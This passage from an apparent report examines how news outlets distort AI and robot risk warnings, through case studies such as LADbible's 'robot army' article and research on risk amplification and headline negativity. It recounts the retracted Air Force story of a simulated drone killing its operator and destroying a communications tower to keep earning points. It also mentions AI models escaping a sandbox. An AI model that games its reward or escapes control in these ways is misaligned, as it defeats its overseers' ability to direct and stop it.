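In September 2025 the British entertainment site LADbible covered the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had just come out. *Experts claim AI will trick humans into creating 'superintelligent' robot army* (Moorhouse, 2025) included a film still from Paramount, captioned "The robot army is coming folks". None of the passages it quotes from the two men mentions a robot.

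Soares does worry about robots that build more robots, but that worry is about whether an AI would still need human workers. Moorhouse supports the separate idea of a robot army mainly by mentioning robots that play sports and speculating that military planners might want some.

A quotation contains a more serious change. Moorhouse quotes Yudkowsky as saying that if any group builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. The book limits this claim to a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with roughly the present understanding of AI. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, attaches the same condition. Without it, the claim is that no superintelligence could ever be safe, which is closer to Yampolskiy's position than to that of Yudkowsky and Soares.

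Moorhouse also reports that the two are urging nations to "immediately bomb" data centres that show signs of superintelligence. They actually propose an international ban, with strikes on data centres as a last resort against anyone who defies it.

In another quotation, someone has evidently cut a sentence about different ways of taking over. The quotation says that a superintelligence "will not offer a fair fight", and the next sentence begins "Only one of them needs to work", but nothing in the article explains what "them" refers to.

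The joking tone ("Fantastic news") makes it hard to know how seriously anyone took the warning. The book's title also leaves out the condition, so LADbible is not solely to blame for omitting it.

### A review of legged robots becomes a "new threat"

The *Science Robotics* paper on legged robots changed less in the retelling. It is mainly a review of engineering, with an ethics section by Robert Sparrow. RBC-Ukraine reduced the engineering to a list of five topics and spent most of its article on the ethics. It wrote in its headline that scientists have warned of a new threat from robots, with jobs, privacy and safety at risk.

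Not all of this is new, since Sparrow was already making the argument about easier wars in 2016. Several of the other concerns are more about people than robots. For example, Sparrow worries about what kicking a robot dog shows about a person's character, and about a small group of owners collecting most of the income from automation.

The article is more careful than its headline. It presents the worries about care robots as questions, such as whether old people want machines to replace human carers and whether the robots' cameras would put vulnerable people under constant surveillance. It ends with the paper's remedy that society should decide democratically how to use these robots instead of leaving the decision to a few engineers or companies. Compared with LADbible's account of the bombing, the article faithfully reports what an expert wants done.

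### The drone that never killed its operator

Journalists can also mislead people by accurately repeating a warning that the expert got wrong. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's write-up, he described a simulated test in which a drone earned points for destroying air-defence missiles, while a human operator had the final say.

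When the operator forbade an attack, the drone lost a chance to score, so it killed the operator. When the trainers then took away points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give it orders.

About a week later, news outlets around the world ran headlines about an AI drone killing its operator, usually with the word "simulated" nearby. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. The society added his correction to its page.

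In this case the false detail came from the expert and reached the press through a professional society. A journalist who checked the headline against the write-up would have found that they agreed. Only a call to Hamilton or the Air Force would have exposed the mistake. The society had also added drama by asking in a subheading whether Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the Terminator films, was already here.

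Hamilton still thought the outcome was plausible, and the logic is sound within limits. It describes the same reward hacking that Christiano worries about. OpenAI's models provided a real example when they broke out of their sandbox in July 2026, though they didn't treat anyone as an obstacle. The correction means the drone story can't be used as evidence, but it doesn't refute the argument the story illustrated.

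### How experts and their institutions add to the drama

According to Times Higher Education, Noel Sharkey decided to court the media because armed forces had begun using unmanned vehicles to kill, and he believed academics have a duty to alert the public to ethical problems in their field. He had already published articles called "March of the killer robots" and "Robot wars are a reality". A press briefing in August 2009 brought more dramatic coverage, even though he said "Terminator-style" robots were not the danger. Anyone who attracts readers with a title like "March of the killer robots" will have trouble getting them to remember that distinction.

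The headline on Fazl Barez's article uses the word "rogue", which suggests a robot that turns on its owner, but his main example is a robot that pours boiling water in the wrong place because it has misunderstood the situation. Editors usually write headlines, so he may not have chosen the word.

The Future of Life Institute is less consistent. In its list of myths, it criticises journalists who illustrate warnings about AI with armed robots. But in *SOUNDING AN AI ALARM*, an Associated Press report from September 2026, Choe quotes the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, as saying that AI companies have realised "they're building Skynet". Skynet controls the armed robots in the Terminator films, so a picture of one would fit Aguirre's quote.

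Universities do some of this too. For its *Q&A* (2024) with Yampolskiy, the University of Louisville, his employer, photographed him in an office full of toy robots. The University of Manchester's research site lists the Daily Express's *Are Killer Robots a threat?* (2018) as media coverage of the roboticist Simon Watson. In the full headline, the newspaper puts "TERMINATOR killers" 20 years away but promises to reveal "the real danger". The listing shows that a university may count such a story among a researcher's achievements, though it doesn't mean that Watson liked the headline.

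Fortune (2023) describes a press conference at the United Nations' "A.I. for Good" event in Geneva, where reporters questioned humanoid robots. One reporter asked the robot Ameca whether it intended to rebel against its creator, Will Jackson, who was sitting next to it. Ameca rolled its eyes and replied that Jackson had been "nothing but kind to me". The journalist raised the idea of a revolt, but the format of the UN event encouraged the question.

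Experts may also tone their warnings down. According to Origo's *Áram nélkül, éhezve, káoszban* (2026), Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that many senior researchers sound far more cautious in the press than in private because they want to seem level-headed. If Coxon is right, an accurate quotation can understate what an expert believes. Outsiders can't easily check this because the conversations are private. Coxon's own post was blunt, accusing companies of "gambling with our lives".

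### Two accounts of the same kick

The kick in Urumqi in June 2026 was caught on video, which gives a rare chance to compare reports of it. NDTV wrote that a humanoid in a blue clown wig "executed a perfect roundhouse kick" on a young child and left the child writhing on the ground. The Online Citizen wrote in *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* that the video "appears to show" the kick, that the robot was "believed to be" a Unitree G1, and that the boy doubled over in pain.

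Both accounts say that the boy was not seriously hurt and mention his mother's complaint that staff reacted slowly. They differ mainly in what their wording implies about the robot. "Perfect" makes the kick sound like a success, as if the robot had meant to hit the boy. The Online Citizen writes about safety procedures at public shows, which leads readers to think about the organisers.

NDTV also reprinted comments from social media. One person wrote that the robot "knew exactly what it was doing" and that the Terminator films were right. Another asked who would be liable for such an injury if we assume the robot was autonomous. NDTV wrote in the summary at the top of its article that the incident "raises questions about liability for harm caused by autonomous robots". Nobody had established who or what was controlling the robot, so a reader who stopped at the summary could easily mistake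 a commenter's assumption for a fact.

Neither outlet is a tabloid, so this comparison can't show that quality papers are more careful. NDTV's article on Dalrymple was among the most careful versions of that interview. A broadcaster may report an expert interview carefully but treat a viral video as entertainment.

### The changes that recur

Headlines tend to present warnings with more certainty than the articles do. In September 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, warned that advanced AI could turn people into something like zoo animals. IBTimes UK's headline, *OpenAI Researcher Claims Humanity Will Be Placed in 'Zoos' for 'Scientific Purposes'* (2026), leaves out the "could" and the "former", though the article's summary includes both. The headline of IBTimes UK's *'Everyone Dead'* (2026) opens with those two words, although the article's summary acknowledges that there is no evidence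 today's AI can seize control by itself.

Journalists also add robots to warnings about software when they introduce those warnings with references to films. The films vary with the audience, but nearly all of them feature robots. Coxon's warning, for example, was about companies racing to build an AI that improves itself. *AI to kill humans?* (Sriram, 2026) introduced it with the killer robots of science-fiction films. *AI Could Kill Us in a Decade* (Kumar, 2026), written for Indian readers, began with the humanoid Chitti from *Robot*, a film starring Rajinikanth.

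The habit is older than the current wave of warnings. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark said that AI was overtaking people "on task after task". The Daily Star's *Superbrainy AI bots 'spell destruction'* (2023) attributed the danger to "AI robots". Seven weeks later, the newspaper also reported the opposing view. Its *AI WILL CRASH BURN* (2023) reported that LeCun considers fears of AI escaping human control "preposterous".

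Occasionally a retelling reverses the advice. Geoffrey Hinton said that "we are doomed" unless people make AI systems care about them, which is a task for the engineers who build the systems. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, citing the Daily Mail, told readers that people must make friends with robots if they don't want to be destroyed. It printed Hinton's actual words a few paragraphs later.

Press reports usually keep the expert's name and field, and any striking number. They mostly keep short quotations too, though not always in full. They drop conditions and time limits more often, especially from headlines, but these often appear further down the page. Readers who finish Origo's article learn that "soon" means within a century and that Yampolskiy's estimate is an extreme one. Reading to the end would not have helped with LADbible's article, where the quotation itself was cut, or with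 the drone story, where the expert himself had made the mistake.

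## Why the press amplifies such warnings, and what that does to readers

Newspapers were changing warnings about dangerous technologies long before AI, and much of the research on how warnings grow concerns nuclear power, chemicals or food. The best-known theory comes from *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which tried to explain why a risk that experts consider minor can cause great public alarm. One of its examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. The radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the company that ran the plant and led to stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power.

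### How a risk grows as people pass it on

In the first stage of the theory, information about a danger travels from one "amplification station" to the next. A station can be a scientist, a government agency, a newspaper, a campaign group or a friend. Each one strengthens some parts of the message, weakens or drops others, and sends on a new version. In the second stage, people respond to what they have heard. Kasperson and colleagues suggest seven main steps:

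1. People take in only some of the information that reaches them.
2. They work out what it means.
3. They draw conclusions from it, often with mental shortcuts.
4. They attach values to it, for example by deciding that the authorities ought to act.
5. They compare their interpretation with those of friends and others who share their outlook.
6. They decide whether to tolerate the risk or do something about it.
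7. They act, alone or in a group.

These actions can in turn affect people far from the original danger. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first. Then consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by more than 25% worldwide.

How much information alarms people depends on how much of it there is, whether experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what its words and images bring to mind. Kasperson and colleagues think that adding or removing a symbol may be the most powerful single way to change a message. The Terminator is such a symbol. With it, the Daily Star could keep Dalrymple's five-year timeframe but change what readers imagined would happen in that time.

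An accident also alarms people more if it seems a sign of worse to come. A train crash that kills many people may cause little stir beyond the victims' families and friends, because everyone understands trains, while a small accident in an unfamiliar system suggests that nobody has it under control. This may be why a humanoid's kick in Urumqi made news abroad, even though it seriously hurt no one and factory robots have been killing workers for decades. Kasperson and colleagues also list resignations on grounds of conscience, which suggest that managers are hiding something. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic fits that description.

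The theory also covers the opposite process. In the 1980s people worried surprisingly little about the well-documented dangers of smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt. So public discussion does not always make a risk look bigger than it is.

Critics find the theory hard to test. The James Hutton Institute's *It was titanic* asks whether the coverage or the risk itself is growing. Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk to compare with a distorted one, which makes it hard to call any coverage excessive. Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Media amplification under the floodlight*, note that researchers still lack clear criteria for deciding whether amplification has happened. Comparing a headline with what the expert said is easier, because it doesn't require knowing the true risk.

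There is some evidence that the amount of amplification depends on the kind of risk. *Social amplification of risk*, an early study of 128 hazardous events, concluded that this dependence was systematic, although social processes also did a lot to shape the consequences.

### Passing a message down a line of people

Researchers can observe the first stage by having people pass a message along a chain, one person at a time. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier did this in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), using triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety is controversial. They ran 15 chains and analysed up to ten people in each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with differing views, then discussed triclosan with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on.

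Most of the information disappeared. In the chain that the researchers describe in detail, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen of them reached the next conversation and only three reached the end, all distorted. People along the chain added seven new pieces, two of which reached the end.

Reassuring statements disappeared faster than alarming ones. In the researchers' fitted curves, the number of reassuring statements at position p in the chain falls as p^−0.96 and the number of alarming ones as p^−0.62. By the tenth person, about 11% of the reassuring statements and 24% of the alarming ones would remain. A message that began with equal numbers of each would end with roughly two alarming statements for every reassuring one. Because it would also have fewer alarming statements than at the start, the balance shifted mainly because people left things out.

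Listeners moved towards the message they heard. Let α₀ be a person's first opinion of the danger, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let σ be the negative share of the positive and negative statements in the message. In the researchers' model, the new opinion is

α = α₀ + s(σ − α₀)

where s is the strength of the influence, about 0.45 in this experiment. Someone who starts at 0.4 and hears a message that is 80% negative would end at 0.58.

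People also tended to adjust the message to fit their own opinion before passing it on, although the link was weak (a correlation of 0.25) and some made it more reassuring. The participants were already fairly worried about chemicals, but in computer simulations, groups that started out unconcerned made the message more reassuring. The process therefore seems to exaggerate whatever people already believe. If journalists and readers already associate AI with a robot revolt, that would help explain why robots keep appearing in stories about software.

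In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) compared how people pass on information about a dreaded risk, nuclear energy, and a milder one, food additives. They put 154 people into 14 chains. The first person in each chain read balanced articles totalling about 1,500 words, and each person wrote a message for the next. Of the positive and negative statements that people passed on, 74% were negative in the nuclear chains and 65% in the food chains. Only the nuclear messages became significantly more negative as they moved down the chain.

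After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches, one where the sixth person saw only the previous message and one where the sixth person also read the original articles. Those who read the articles distorted far fewer statements (20% compared with 61%), but their messages about nuclear energy were not significantly less negative. Only seven chains were about nuclear energy, so a modest improvement could easily have gone undetected. Still, the result suggests that a journalist who goes back to the original interview may get the facts right but keep the alarming tone.

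Neither experiment was about robots or AI, and the participants were not journalists. Unlike the people in the chains, reporters can phone the expert, but they also have to attract readers.

### Clicks, press offices and pictures

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) measured how negative words in headlines affect clicks. It used data from Upworthy, an American website known for clickbait, which randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. The researchers analysed 12,448 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015, covering 53,699 headlines and 205 million views. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by about 1%.

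This is strong evidence of a small effect. The average click rate was 1.39%, so another negative word would raise clicks per 100,000 views from 1,390 to about 1,422. A site with millions of visitors might well want that increase.

The researchers had also predicted that words expressing fear would attract clicks, but these words slightly reduced them. Words expressing sadness increased clicks, and the result for anger was inconclusive. The stories were mostly about subjects such as politics, parenting and entertainment, so readers might react differently to fear in a headline about AI. Frightening headlines may also spread through sharing, which earlier research links to fear and anger. The experiment gives more support to the idea that bad news attracts readers than to the idea that frightening news does. It cannot show whether IBTimes UK gained any readers by opening a headline with "Everyone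 Dead".

Newsrooms also save time by printing text that others have written. The Jamaica Gleaner got its story about Dalrymple from an agency, and any other outlet that printed the same text would have repeated the word "alarmed". Organisations can add drama before a journalist is involved, as the Royal Aeronautical Society did with its subheading about Skynet. There seems to be no good measurement of how often press releases about robots are exaggerated.

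Much of the material that reaches newsrooms comes from companies with something to sell, and it pushes coverage towards optimism. Reuters Institute's 2018 study *An Industry-Led Debate* analysed eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements, according to the institute's later piece *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. These figures show that reporters often followed the industry's news, but they don't measure how much company text was copied.

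LADbible's film still may not be typical of how the press illustrates AI, though it is a good example of the humanoids and cyborgs that critics often complain about. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (2025) examined 818 images from articles about AI published in six German print media in 2019 and 2022–23, and found that people, rather than robots, were the dominant subject.

### How much of the coverage is alarming

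B.T. asked its Danish readers whether a Terminator scenario was close, but a lot of Danish reporting on AI is positive. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) classified 498 articles about AI in Danish companies by hand, rating 47% as positive and 32% as neutral. One would expect good news in articles about companies, though, so these figures are weak evidence of how Danish newspapers handle warnings.

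Leading newspapers elsewhere seem more cautious. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three prominent American dailies wrote more about everyday uses and present effects than about speculative futures. Their tone was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or sellers. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found their reporting more critical than researchers had assumed.

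Coverage has probably become darker over time. Opgenhaffen, a media researcher at KU Leuven, studied articles on AI and automation in the New York Times and the Washington Post from 1985 to 2020 and found more optimism than pessimism. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used software to identify passages about danger by words such as "risk", "harm" and "safety". Such passages became significantly more common after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Counting words this way doesn't distinguish exaggerated warnings from sober ones.

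Stories about extinction are still a small part of AI coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used GPT-4o to identify and categorize the harms in each article, and found harms in 16,312 of them. About half of these covered harms to society, such as job losses and political deception, and a third covered legal matters such as privacy and discrimination. Only 7.2% covered existential risks, which included extinction and loss of control. That is fewer than 3% of the whole sample.

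The count is rough. The researchers checked 1,060 harms by hand and found that GPT-4o had put about 15% of them in a plainly wrong category. They also couldn't retrieve most of the articles they had identified, many of which were behind paywalls. And the study does not measure exaggeration, because it would count a faithful report of Christiano's lecture in the same way as a story about a robot army.

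An outlet's politics makes some difference to which risks it covers. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks in 9.1% of their articles about harms, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a study of six countries, found that right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious use, and left-leaning ones about economic, social and environmental harm.

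No study seems to compare how tabloids and other newspapers cover AI or robots. The nearest comparison that Allaham and colleagues mention is from the Netherlands, where business newspapers were generally more favourable to AI than national ones. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that tabloids exaggerate more, but the examples of the Daily Star and LADbible aren't enough to establish it. Studies of how the press covers robots in particular are also scarce. In Latin America, news stories about social robots mostly show them caring for or assisting people, and stories of conflict are uncommon.

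These studies are evidence against the view that press coverage is constantly alarming. Only about one in 36 articles in the 27-country sample mentioned an existential risk, though that might be the one a reader remembered. Optimistic coverage can also make alarming coverage more believable, because both tend to overstate what the machines can do. A reader who has seen a company's film of a humanoid robot doing housework has less reason to doubt a story about a robot army.

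### Do stories of catastrophe crowd out other concerns?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing harm. They worried that stories of extinction would distract from present problems such as bias and misinformation. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* shared this concern.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophic AI risks distracts people from present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic risk. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers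 used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in content rather than style.

The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third (about 7% and 6% of the scale's range). In the third experiment, every group still considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

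The results were mixed on whether reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In the first experiment, catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms. In the second, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests (p = 0.051). In the third, which was larger, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain.

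Reassuring results, like warnings, can be presented to the public as more certain than they are. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair reading of their results, but their paper's title and the publicity for it were firmer. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Announcing the paper online, Hoes dropped the "automatically" and wrote that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the announcement and welcomes the finding but objects to that phrase.

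The experiments also measured only people's opinions after they had read a few headlines, while some critics worry about what governments and funders do. A ministry could spend its whole AI budget on preventing extinction even if voters cared just as much about bias. Newspapers also have limited space. Bryce and colleagues analysed 271,854 American news articles about risk from 2000 to 2021 and found that COVID-19 displaced other risk news. So one danger can crowd out another in the news, even if readers can worry about both. But the pandemic dominated the news for months, and stories about AI and extinction are far less common.

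Talk of extinction may not be an effective way to raise the alarm. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that it has failed to produce lasting public action because people avoid the subject of death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the story involves them. Based partly on a test of messages with 1,063 people, the paper reports that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. This fits the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which people found present harms more believable.

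The effect of killer-robot pictures is less clear. Some people draw on threatening machines from films when they explain in their own words what they know about AI, so readers probably understand such a picture at once. There seems to be no good experiment on whether it changes their opinions. Researchers could run one fairly cheaply by giving two groups the same article about Dalrymple, illustrated for one group with a still from *Terminator* and for the other with a photograph of a data centre, and asking what he had predicted. About 390 readers in each group would give them an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small difference, a fifth of a standard deviation.

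### Whether vivid warnings serve the public

Noel Sharkey sought publicity because he thought the public was overlooking a real danger, and there is a respectable argument for doing so. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. A one-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would kill a million people amounts to 1,000 deaths on average, as many as an accident certain to kill 1,000. On this view, an extinction risk of even 1% belongs in the news, and a striking headline may be the only way to get most people to read about it. Kasperson and colleagues also thought public alarm could sometimes correct experts who had defined a risk too narrowly.

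The argument is a sound reason to pay attention to a warning, but not to change it. If the true figure is alarming enough for the front page, there should be no need to exaggerate it. A newspaper can report a 10% chance of catastrophe there without presenting it as a certainty or adding robots that the expert never mentioned.

Critics of sensational reporting often say that false alarms reduce trust, so that readers will ignore the next warning even if it is right. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it directly for AI or robots. Bearth and Siegrist (2021), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, question both the widespread belief that public trust has collapsed and the way research on amplification treats trust. Losing trust is not always bad, because a reader who stops believing a newspaper that regularly exaggerates has learned something useful, provided they don't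 stop believing the experts too.

False alarms might also leave some readers frightened of something that was never likely, while others stop listening. Kasperson and colleagues quote the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them, and the nuclear chains in Jagiello and Hills' experiment stayed negative even after someone had reread the balanced articles. An experiment could distinguish these effects by showing people the story that a drone had killed its operator, then the Air Force's denial, and later a well-supported warning about AI.

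Even if trust stays the same, exaggeration can do harm by leading readers to want the wrong remedy. A reader who expects a robot army because of LADbible might support limits on robots, which would do little about an AI that manipulates people or breaks into computers. The article's line about bombing data centres could also put readers off the international ban that Yudkowsky and Soares actually propose.
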